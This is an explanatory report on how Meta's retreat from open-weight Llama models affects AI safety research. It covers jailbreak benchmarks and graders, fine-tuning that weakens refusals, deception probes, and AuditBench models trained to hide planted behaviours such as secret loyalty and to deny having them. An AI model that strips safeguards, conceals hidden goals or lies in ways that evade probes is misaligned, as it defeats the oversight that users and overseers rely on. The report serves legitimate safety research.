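# Meta's retreat from open frontier models and the risk to safety research built on Llama

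## Open-weight models, Llama and supplier risk

Llama is a family of large language models that Meta released between February 2023 and April 2025. From the second version on, anyone who accepted Meta's licence could download the models and run them on their own hardware for research or business. AI safety researchers did much of their work on these copies because many of their experiments require access to a model's internals. In April 2026 Meta released a new flagship model, Muse Spark, which researchers could not download and study in this way. Meta began publishing models again between August and October 2026, but not its strongest ones. The episode is a test of how much one company's change of plan can damage research built on its products.

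A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Training sets the model's parameters, also called weights, the billions of numbers that determine those predictions. An open-weight model is one whose weights outsiders can download and run. With a closed model, outsiders can only send inputs to the developer's computers, through an app or a programming interface (API), and read the outputs. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time, and it may be open or closed. "Open-weight" means less than "open-source". For example, Meta released the weights of its last 2024 model but not the training data or training code, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* entry.

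### What a researcher can do with the weights

A researcher with only a closed model can study the text it writes. Some APIs also return the probability of an output, but *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that this is far from universal and that the calculation is neither transparent nor exactly repeatable. A researcher with the weights can see the probability of every possible next token and the model's internal states, which are the numbers each layer computes to make a prediction. That is enough to answer many questions about how a model works, but tracing where a behaviour came from often also requires the training data or copies of the model saved during training, which open weights don't include.

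The most detailed count of how researchers use this access comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) took up to 100 of the most cited papers that name each of eight open model families in their title or abstract. After excluding papers that only mention the model or only send it prompts, they had 258 papers that needed the weights (242 without duplicates). For comparison, they collected 137 papers that used closed models, nearly all of them GPT-4 or Claude 3, and sorted both sets into eight kinds of use.

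| Use | What the researcher does | Needs the weights? | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further for one task or subject | Mostly | 67% |
| Examination | Analyses parameters, internal activity or architecture | Mostly | 27% |
| Compression | Shrinks the model or stores its numbers less precisely | Always | 27% |
| Modification | Alters the model in some other way, such as editing a layer | Always | 16% |
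| Continued pretraining | Extends general knowledge with a large body of text | Always | 8% |
| Combination | Merges models or parts of models | Always | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measures how models run on different machines | Always | 1% |
| Prompting | Sends inputs and studies the outputs | No | Not counted |

All 129 GPT-4 and Claude 3 papers prompted the model without fine-tuning it. Miller and colleagues had to search separately to find eight papers that fine-tuned an OpenAI model through OpenAI's API. In mid-2025 that API accepted 512 MB of data by default, half of what it had accepted when the study began. Users could adjust a few settings and see three measures of training progress, but they could never see what was changing inside the model.

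Examination, fine-tuning and modification matter most to safety research. Interpretability research examines a model's internals to explain its behaviour. Much of the work on attacks also depends on examination, since a researcher with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would shift the output. One team in the CSET sample used such calculations to alter images so that the images controlled a model's answer more than 80% of the time. Fine-tuning lets researchers give a model a known flaw and then check whether their methods can find it. In one example of modification, a team in Singapore identified layers of Llama 2 and Mistral that were critical to safety and edited them. The edited models resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safety training) and still answered ordinary questions well.

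The boundary is not always clear. Another team in the sample used a handful of training examples to weaken the refusals of both Llama 2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI's API was enough for this because the team was testing whether the outputs would change and didn't need to see why.

Outsiders can also use open weights to check a developer's safety claims, a benefit that *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that releasing weights lets more people test a model for weaknesses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts ease of study among the benefits, but warns that some models might enable acute misuse once their weights are released, even with safeguards. Users can remove safeguards through further training, and developers cannot monitor what they do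 afterwards.

### Llama from 2023 to the end of 2024

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered the first Llama models under a noncommercial licence to researchers, whose applications Meta judged case by case. The models came in four sizes, measured in parameters, so a 7B model has seven billion. About a week after the release, somebody put the weights on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Five months later, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) released the next version, *Llama 2*, for research and commercial use. They released both a base model, which had only been pretrained on text, and a chat model tuned for conversation. They also trained a 34B version but held it back because they lacked time to red-team it, or deliberately attack it to find dangerous behaviour.

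| Release | Date | Sizes | Base model released? | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 7B, 13B, 33B, 65B | Yes, and no tuned version | Noncommercial research, by application |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7B, 13B, 70B | Yes | Research and commercial use |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 8B, 70B | Yes | Commercial use, but no using outputs to improve other language models |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8B, 70B, 405B | Yes | Ban on that use of outputs lifted |
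| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | 1B and 3B (text), 11B and 90B (text and images) | Yes | Image models not licensed to people and companies based in the EU |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | 70B | No | Much as for Llama 3.1 |

Llama 3.1 was the high point of Meta's open-weight releases. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that its 405B model took almost 50 times as much computation to train as the largest Llama 2. The model scored 87.3% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 85.1% for GPT-4 and 89.1% for GPT-4o. Researchers could therefore examine the internals of a model that was close to the best closed ones of its day. Meta also loosened the licence. Mitchell's line-by-line comparison, *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), found that Meta had deleted the clause against using Llama's outputs to improve other language models. That clause had hindered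 distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

The last of these models comes with a free licence that allows copying, modification and redistribution. The licence is printed in full on the *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* page of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for permission, and anyone who distributes a model made by further training or adapting Llama must put "Llama" at the start of its name. Few of these conditions cause problems for a university lab, but one clause in the acceptable use policy might, because it forbids deliberately removing safety measures. Read literally, the clause covers some of the experiments that safety researchers do to learn how fragile those measures are.

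Llama became a default choice partly because it came in sizes that suited anything from a laptop to a server, and nearly every release paired a base model with a tuned one. The software was also ready at launch. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) lists more than 25 partners with services on the first day and says Meta had worked on support in advance with projects such as vLLM and PyTorch, which researchers use to run and train models. By then, Meta had counted over 300 million downloads of all Llama versions. Popular models also tend to attract more research, because new results on them are easier to compare with earlier ones.

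In CSET's figures, 58 of the 100 papers that Miller and colleagues reviewed for Llama 2 needed the model's weights, as did 50 of the 100 for Llama 3. Other models had similar proportions (66 for Mistral and 49 for GPT-2). Llama stood out more for the number of papers that mentioned it. In searches between September 2024 and January 2025, they found 522 papers with at least two citations that named Llama 2 and 226 that named Llama 3. Mistral had 197, and the first version of Qwen, the Alibaba family to which many researchers later moved, had 35. Only GPT-2 had more than Llama 2, with 1,163, and it had been out four years longer. The searches missed papers that use a model without naming it in the title or abstract, and they covered all kinds of AI research, so the counts don't show what share of safety research used Llama.

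### Dense models, mixture-of-experts models and memory

Size matters to researchers mainly because it decides what hardware they need. The rule of thumb is

memory for the weights (GB) ≈ parameters (billions) × bytes per parameter.

Developers usually publish weights at 16-bit precision, which takes two bytes per parameter, so an 8B model needs about 16 GB and a 70B model about 140 GB. *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) compares that 140 GB with the 80 GB on an H100, a standard data-centre graphics processor (GPU), so a 70B model at 16 bits needs two of them. Storing each parameter in four bits cuts the requirement to 35 GB but makes the model somewhat less accurate. This let the programmer Simon Willison run a 70B model on an Apple computer with 64 GB. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 GB at 16 bits, more than a typical server with eight such GPUs can hold, and Meta also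 prepared an 8-bit version that fits on one server.

Running a model also takes working memory, because for every token in a conversation it stores intermediate results that it will use for later tokens. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and each stores two sets of 8 × 128 numbers per token at two bytes apiece. That makes about 0.33 MB per token, or 1.3 GB for a text of 4,096 tokens. (*How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* gives 160 MB, but the dimensions it lists yield the larger figure.) Fine-tuning all of a model's parameters takes several times the memory of running it. A doctoral student with one good GPU can therefore work with an 8B model, while a 70B model requires a lab with a cluster or a cloud budget.

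All the Llama models up to 3.3 are dense, meaning that they use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need any of the experts, so all of them must normally stay loaded. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters that uses 10 billion for each token does roughly the arithmetic of a 10B dense model, but its weights fill 200 GB. Meta's Llama Team chose the dense design for Llama 3 to keep training stable, which also benefited researchers with modest hardware. Meta switched to mixture-of-experts with Llama 4 in April 2025.

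### Supplier risk

Supplier risk is the chance that a change in a supplier's strategy harms work that depends on its product. For a model, the four parts of this risk are access, succession, fit and terms.

Access means whether researchers can still run the old model. Closed models do poorly on this. Miller and colleagues point out that when a developer retires a version, nobody can replicate the findings that depend on it.

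Succession is whether a newer model is released on the same terms as the last. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but kept GPT-3 and GPT-4 closed, so researchers who had built their methods on GPT-2 could not apply them to the later models.

A new model can be open and still be unsuitable for a particular study. Some experiments need a base model, and Meta released Llama 3.3 without one. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a study of how alignment training limits the advice a model will give, compares the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Because the two share an architecture, differences in their behaviour isolate the effect of the tuning. Researchers could not make this comparison with Llama 3.3 alone.

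The terms of Meta's Llama licence became more generous with Llama 3.1, but two months later Meta tightened them for some users. In *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, Durner quotes the notice by which Meta blocked downloads of the Llama 3.2 image models from the European Union. The text-only models introduced alongside them in Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) stayed available there.

Open weights remove most of the risk of losing access to a model, but they don't ensure that a successor will be released. The Llama 3.3 licence has no expiry date. Meta may end it if the user breaches its terms, and the user must then delete the model. A user who sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property also loses the licence. Meta has no right under the licence to recall the weights simply because its plans have changed. The licence also allows redistribution, so a university can keep sharing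 its copy, with the licence attached, even if Meta takes down the download page.

A lab that already had Llama 3.1 8B could keep using it when Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. Four months later, *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) still used the tuned version of that model, which was by then two years old. It trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separately interpretable features, on each of the model's 32 layers. This work required nothing new from Meta, but researchers could not check whether the same features appear in Meta's newest flagship.

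## Safety research that was built on Llama

Safety researchers usually worked with one particular Llama release, and many of their tools work only with that release. They used these releases for four main kinds of work: safeguard tests, interpretability tools, lie detectors, and audits of models with planted flaws. Researchers can still run the Llama models used in all four. Some of the benchmarks and services around those models have stalled or closed, though not always because of Meta.

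### Safeguard benchmarks and Llama Guard

A safeguard benchmark sends harmful requests to a target model and counts how often the model complies. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so a second model, the grader, usually classifies them as harmful or not. Researchers used Llama as both target and grader.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, wrote 510 harmful tasks and ran 18 automated attacks against 33 models and defences. Their main measure is

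attack success rate = answers the grader marks as harmful ÷ attempts.

HarmBench grades most of its tasks with a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B chat. It uses an open-weight grader because a developer can change a closed model without warning or withdraw it within a year. In its tests, no attack worked against every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Larger models in a family were no harder to attack than smaller ones, but some families were much more resistant than others. The 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 had the lowest average attack success rates.

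The choice of grader can change such results considerably. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six graders on 300 answers. Three experts labelled 200 of them and agreed about 95% of the time. The other 100 were harmless examples that resemble harmful ones.

| Grader | Underlying model | Agreement with the labels | Harmless answers marked harmful | Harmful answers missed |
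|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B with a custom prompt | Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4 | Closed | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3 8B | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| HarmBench's grader | Llama 2 13B | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard | Llama 2 7B | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Matching of fixed phrases | None | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |

Four of the six graders were Llama models. Chao and colleagues chose Llama 3 70B because it graded as well as GPT-4 and its weights would stay the same. They had ruled out Llama 3 8B because it often refused to judge harmful text. Anyone who replaces the grader now would have to regrade the old attacks before comparing them with new ones, so keeping the old model matters more for a benchmark than getting a better one.

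JailbreakBench also uses a fixed set of target models. Two are open-weight: Llama 2 7B chat and Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other researchers made from Llama 2. The other two are date-stamped versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The strongest of the four attacks in the first evaluation succeeded on 90% of 100 harmful tasks against Llama 2 and on 78% against GPT-4. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of harmless requests on the same topics, while Vicuna refused 9%. Some of Llama 2's apparent robustness may therefore have come from a general tendency to refuse.

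Neither benchmark has switched to newer Llama models. In March 2025, forum user racinkc1 (2025) reported in *Expanding HarmBench* that the Center for AI Safety, which helped create HarmBench, had said it planned no follow-up. That was a month before Llama 4 came out, so Meta's later change of strategy cannot explain the lack of a follow-up. Ecosyste.ms' *jailbreakbench*, a software index entry from about August 2025, lists a 2024 version of JailbreakBench as the latest release. JailbreakBench's instructions for submitting an attack still call for results on Vicuna and Llama 2.

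Researchers can go on using both, but they can learn little about the safeguards of current models from results on 2023 models. JailbreakBench also has a small access problem, because its software normally runs open models through Together AI, a hosting company. If Together AI drops an old model, users must run it themselves, which takes a small server for the 70B grader. There are newer benchmarks, such as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which sets out one procedure from experiment design through grading and reporting.

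Meta's own contribution to this work was Llama Guard, a series of classifiers that read a prompt or an answer and decide whether it breaks a list of rules. The first version came out in December 2023. *Llama Guard* (2023) compares it with OpenAI's moderation API on several sets of prompts, with 1 as a perfect score. On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 to OpenAI's 0.764, which is unsurprising because Meta had trained it on the same rules. OpenAI's test set gives a more useful comparison. Llama Guard scored 0.847 there to OpenAI's 0.856, without training on any examples from that set.

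| Classifier | Llama model it came from |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Llama 2 7B |
| Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3 8B |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | Llama 4 Scout |

Others then adapted the classifiers further. For example, *ExpGuard* (2026) describes two Aegis-Guard classifiers that their developers made by fine-tuning the first Llama Guard.

Meta released Llama Guard 4 on 29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. It was the fourth version in 17 months, but Meta released no more in the next eleven, and its *Model Cards & Prompt formats* still called Llama Guard 4 the company's latest safeguard model in March 2026. NVIDIA still listed it in August 2026, and older versions also remain in use. In September 2026, *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) used Llama Guard 3 8B as a point of comparison and mistakenly described it as Meta's newest.

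These classifiers are probably the easiest to replace of all the tools built on Llama. They need only a model's inputs and outputs, not its internal activity, so a classifier from one company can guard a model from another. Alternatives were already available when *AprielGuard* (2025) compared three versions of Llama Guard with open-weight classifiers from OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family.

### Goodfire's sparse autoencoders

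Interpretability tools are tied much more closely to one model. In January 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire published two sparse autoencoders, one for layer 19 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B and one for layer 50 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers (8,192 of them in the 70B model). A sparse autoencoder rewrites that list as a sum of features:

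h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here h is the list of numbers, b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Training adjusts the directions so that the sum comes close to h while nearly all the f values are zero. A person can then work out what a feature represents by reading the texts in which it is active. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* reports 91 features active at once for the smaller model and 121 for the larger. Goodfire trained both autoencoders on a public collection of a million chatbot conversations.

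The directions are meaningful only in the model and layer the autoencoder was trained on. Llama 3.1 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so the autoencoder trained on the 70B model cannot take its activations as input. Even two models with layers of the same width would arrange their features differently. Researchers would therefore have to train a new autoencoder to continue the work on a successor model.

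Researchers can use features to steer a model as well as to read it. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while raising the strength of a feature for talking like a pirate. The first pirate phrases appeared at a strength of 0.4, and the whole style changed at about 0.5. At 0.6 the model still had most facts right apart from the galaxy's size, but at 1.0 many were wrong, and at 1.4 all of them were. Claude, which graded the answers for style and coherence, still gave high marks at 1.4, so the automatic grades did not reflect the factual errors that steering caused.

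McGrath and colleagues also point out that the autoencoders capture only part of what the model computes. Before release, the team removed features it considered harmful and features that never became active, which together made up about 30% of the 8B autoencoder and 3.5% of the 70B one. Safety researchers could ask for the full versions.

Goodfire offered a service called Ember around these files. It described Ember as the first hosted interpretability API. The service let people read and steer Llama's features without running a 70B model themselves, and it supplied the labels for what each feature stands for. By April 2025 Goodfire was describing Ember as a general platform for many AI models, and in February 2026 it added a notice to McGrath and colleagues' post that the demonstration interface and API were deprecated.

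By then there was a partial replacement. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the features of language models, began hosting Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's autoencoder in November 2025. According to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, users could submit up to four prompts of 256 tokens at a time, and from 22 November they could also steer the model. The site generated its own feature labels automatically. But in January 2026 Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* listed the search for features in new text as switched off, and one feature page still online in June 2026 had no label.

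The autoencoders themselves are still usable because Goodfire released them for download, so a researcher with enough hardware can run them without Goodfire or Neuronpedia. Researchers who relied on Ember had to change tools because Goodfire, not Meta, changed its plans. New interpretability work on Llama has continued since April 2025, mostly on the small model. Neuronpedia hosts a later set of autoencoders for seven layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with a matching set for Qwen 2.5 7B.

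### Deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B

A probe is a simpler tool than an autoencoder and looks for one property at a time. Most deception probes compute

score = w · h + c,

where h is the model's internal activity, averaged over the words of an answer, and w and c are numbers that the probe learns from examples of lies and honest answers. A high score suggests a lie. The calculation costs almost nothing, and in principle it can catch a lie that looks perfectly normal on the page.

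The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe from early 2025 that many deception probes follow. Researchers put the same factual sentence after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to deceive, then train the probe to tell the two apart. In the original tests, such probes scored above 0.96 on tasks such as detecting concealed insider trading. They did worse elsewhere, and sometimes flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive. To find out why results varied so much, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B.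 The wording of the two instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation. They repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B and got 71.0%, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one model.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., November 2026) is the most detailed recent study with Llama 3.3 70B as its main model, and it appeared almost two years after the model was released. It used Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open-weight models. In the hardest part of the benchmark, a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question even though other tests show that it knows. The benchmark's standard probe scored 0.12 on Llama's answers in that part, far worse than guessing.

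Al Zami and colleagues tried to detect lies without training on any. They had the model play 12 deceptive and 13 honest roles, recorded its internal activity, and took the difference:

role-play direction = average over deceptive roles − average over honest roles.

They then built a second direction to represent whether the model knows an answer, using 60 questions that a 70B model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. After every question, they inserted "I do not know the answer" as the model's reply. Because the reply was always the same, any difference between the two groups had to come from the questions or from what the model knew about them.

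The role-play direction carried over to new kinds of lie better than probes trained on a single dataset on three of the four models, including Llama, but it failed on Qwen. On Llama, a probe trained on several datasets at once did equally well outside the hardest part, where both scored about 0.92. The role-play direction also responded largely to wording. When Al Zami and colleagues tested it on 78 lies and 112 honest denials by Llama that all used exactly the same sentence, it did no better than a random direction. The knowledge direction could separate lies from identical honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third.

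None of this work has produced a reliable lie detector. When Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1% of honest answers would be flagged, no detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. In September 2026, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They collected 8,916 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, half of them in the voice of characters such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians. They tested eight earlier probes, and each failed at least one check of whether it confused truth with something that often accompanies it, such as following instructions.

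A probe's weights, like an autoencoder's directions, are specific to one layer of one model, but a probe is quick to retrain. The labelled answers used to train and test it take longer to replace. Researchers prefer to test a probe on lies the model itself produced, and they need separate evidence that the model "believed" otherwise. Much of that material already exists for Llama 3.3 70B, including Liars' Bench and a set released by the UK AI Security Institute. Al Zami and colleagues trained one comparison probe on 3,285 labelled Llama answers from the institute's set. None of this material would exist for a new Meta model at first, which is one reason an old model can remain attractive after better ones appear.

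Llama is no longer the obvious choice for new probe studies. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.5, including a model with 397 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) applied the earlier method to Chinese models that make false statements about censored subjects. These models suit that purpose better than Llama because researchers don't have to train them to state falsehoods.

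### AuditBench and other model organisms

Some researchers train a flaw into a model to test whether an audit finds it. They call the result a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

The largest such collection on Llama is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026), which gave Llama 3.3 70B Instruct one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or showing secret loyalty to a country. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training either on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, or on 40,000 invented documents that described the model as having it. At first the models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, so they were also trained not to, again in two ways. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

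They didn't have to store 56 full copies of a 70B model. They used a method called LoRA, which leaves each large matrix W in the model unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it has about 67 million entries. At the size Sheshadri and colleagues chose, B and A together have about one million. The adapter therefore takes little compute to train and is easy to share, but it works only with the model they trained it on, because BA is a correction to that model's W.

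Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then audited each of the 56 models. It could always chat with the target, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits per model with each set of tools, or 896 audits per set.

| What the auditor could use | Successful audits |
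|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that wrote varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a second model that wrote varied beginnings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty inside the model | 22.3% |

Goodfire's layer-50 autoencoder, also among the tools, helped little with any kind of target. Some tools that read or changed the model's internals did help with the easier targets, chiefly models trained on documents and given the weaker of the two trainings against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool turned up good evidence, the auditor could fail to use it. The best tools worked from the target's text alone and so did not need access to its weights, but nobody could have built the 56 targets in this way without Llama's weights.

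AuditBench came out ten months after Llama 4, but Sheshadri and colleagues still built it on Llama 3.3 70B, a model from December 2024. They also released a Qwen 3 14B version of every model organism. Older Llama organisms were still available in June 2026, when Hugging Face listed Llama 3.3 70B derivatives that Rowan Wang, one of the AuditBench researchers, had last updated in February 2025.

Such models may not be realistic. Al Zami and colleagues cite work from 2026 which found that models trained to lie often don't hold the belief they are supposed to be hiding, so a detector that fails on one may have had no hidden belief to find. In the 2026 work, researchers also built a new set of organisms using two 27B Qwen models and checked what each one believed. So far, researchers have added newer organisms on other model families while continuing to use the Llama ones.

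### Why the 70B size was useful

Llama 3.3 70B was large enough to show the behaviour researchers wanted to study and small enough for many of them to run. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested deception probes on Llama and Qwen models of different sizes. On models with 1.5 billion parameters, the probes did no better than chance. Above 7 billion, they were right 70–80% of the time, and on versions trained to reason step by step, they exceeded 90%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the results show why very small models are unsuitable but not that 70 billion parameters are necessary.

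Other studies give more specific reasons for using a larger model. A study of lies about knowledge needs a knowledgeable model, and Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered all 70 of Al Zami and colleagues' candidate questions for their "known" set. A study that plants a behaviour needs a model that can keep up a role without revealing the behaviour, so that it is hard to find. Size also made Llama useful as a research tool. Von Klinski and colleagues used the 70B model to judge the answers in their dataset, a task similar to one that Llama 3 8B had often refused in JailbreakBench.

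Researchers could obtain the necessary hardware, since the weights fit on two data-centre GPUs, but they could also work without their own GPUs. Al Zami and colleagues at BRAC University in Bangladesh ran their experiments remotely on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs open-weight models and lets researchers read and change the models' internal activity. An ordinary hosting company returns only text, which a probe can't use.

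### The missing base model

Sheshadri and colleagues compared each of their 56 models with the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to confirm that the planted behaviour had taken hold. Nobody outside Meta can check the effect of Meta's own tuning in the same way, because Meta did not release a Llama 3.3 base model.

Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that lie-detection probes confuse lying with disobedience because tuning teaches models to be both honest and obedient. The direct test would be to look for the same confusion in the base version of Llama 3.3, which isn't available. The nearest substitute is the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, but any difference between it and Llama 3.3 could come from other changes Meta made between July and December 2024.

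Model organisms have a related problem with the order of training. If a commercial model learned a flaw from its pretraining text, the developer's safety tuning would come afterwards and might hide the flaw without removing it. AuditBench reversed this order by training on the invented documents after Meta's tuning. Researchers could get the order right by tuning a base model themselves, but they would have to use Llama 3.1 or another family.

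### Hosting of Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B has a base version, but it is too large for most university labs to run, so they depend on someone else to host it. Meta's licence does not require any company to keep hosting it, and it is unclear which companies still offered it at the end of 2026. Researchers could study the model's answers through an ordinary host, but to use probes or autoencoders they would need a service like NDIF, which gives access to the model's internal activations.

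Losing the 405B model would do limited damage to the research described here. The main studies of probes and model organisms used no Llama model larger than 70B, and neither did Goodfire or the two safeguard benchmarks. The loss would matter more to anyone who wants to know whether findings from the 70B model hold in a larger Llama model.

The table sets out how each line of research stands on the four parts of supplier risk.

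| Line of research | Access | Succession | Fit | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard tests (Llama 2 and 3; Llama Guard) | Old targets and graders still run, though hosts may drop them | Llama Guard 4 in April 2025, and nothing newer by March 2026 | Old targets reveal little about current models, but the classifiers can guard other companies' models | Llama 3's licence bars using the grader's output to improve other language models |
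| Goodfire's autoencoders (Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B) | Files still available; Goodfire's API deprecated in February 2026; Neuronpedia hosts the 70B one | Newer autoencoders cover other developers' models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | Each works with one layer of one model | Goodfire applies the Llama 3.3 licence to the 70B autoencoder |
| Deception probes (Llama 3.3 70B) | Weights available, and NDIF runs the model remotely | Newer studies add or switch to Gemma, Qwen and Nemotron | A new model needs a retrained probe and newly labelled lies | No known obstacle to reading the model's activity |
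| Model organisms (Llama 3.3 70B) | AuditBench's models are public | Newer organisms use Qwen | Adapters work only with the original model, which has no base version | Names must start with "Llama", and the ban on removing safety measures may cover some experiments |

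## The release of Llama 4 in April 2025

Safety researchers had built their tools on Llama models from 2023 and 2024. Llama 4, which Meta released on 5 April 2025, was the obvious candidate to replace them. It disappointed many people who tried it, and Meta's use of a special version in a well-known ranking added to the disappointment. For most safety groups, though, the size of the new models was a bigger obstacle than their quality.

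### Scout, Maverick and Behemoth

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced three models but offered only two, Scout and Maverick, for download. The third, Behemoth, was still in training.

| Model | Total parameters | Active for each token | Experts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 109B | 17B | 16 | Weights released |
| Maverick | 400B | 17B | 128 | Weights released |
| Behemoth | Nearly 2,000B | 288B | 16 | Previewed, never released |

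The Llama 4 releases were Meta's first mixture-of-experts models, and all accept images as well as text. Maverick alternates ordinary layers with mixture-of-experts layers, in which every token passes through one shared expert and one of 128 others.

Meta distilled Maverick from Behemoth and credited this with large gains in quality. It also reported that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks, but outsiders were never able to check these results.

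Meta had planned to release Behemoth at its developer conference in late April, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away*. The date slipped to June and then to "fall or later" because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough, according to reporting relayed by Nusca (2025) in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*. In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but was holding it back because of poor internal results. Analytics India Magazine's account of the same report said that teams stopped testing the model after Meta announced a new superintelligence lab.

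Senior members of that lab had also discussed developing a closed model instead. According to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, a Meta spokesperson replied that the company's position on open models had not changed and that it had never released everything it developed. *The Llama 4 Herd*, a set of technical notes from January 2026, still listed Behemoth only as a preview. Meta's next flagship model, Muse Spark, was closed.

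Researchers could therefore download Maverick but not Behemoth, its teacher model. If Maverick behaves oddly, they cannot check whether it picked up the behaviour from Behemoth. Llama 3.1 405B remained the largest Llama model they could download, slightly larger than Maverick.

### Announced and measured performance

Meta said that Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks. It also said that Maverick matched DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, on reasoning and coding with less than half the active parameters.

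Independent results were somewhat lower. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports figures from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers. On an index of seven tests, Maverick scored 49, compared with 50 for GPT-4o and 53 for DeepSeek V3. Scout scored 36, about level with GPT-4o mini. Part of the shortfall, especially Scout's, came from the format of the answers. Within days, Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A", which raised Scout to 43 and Maverick to 50.

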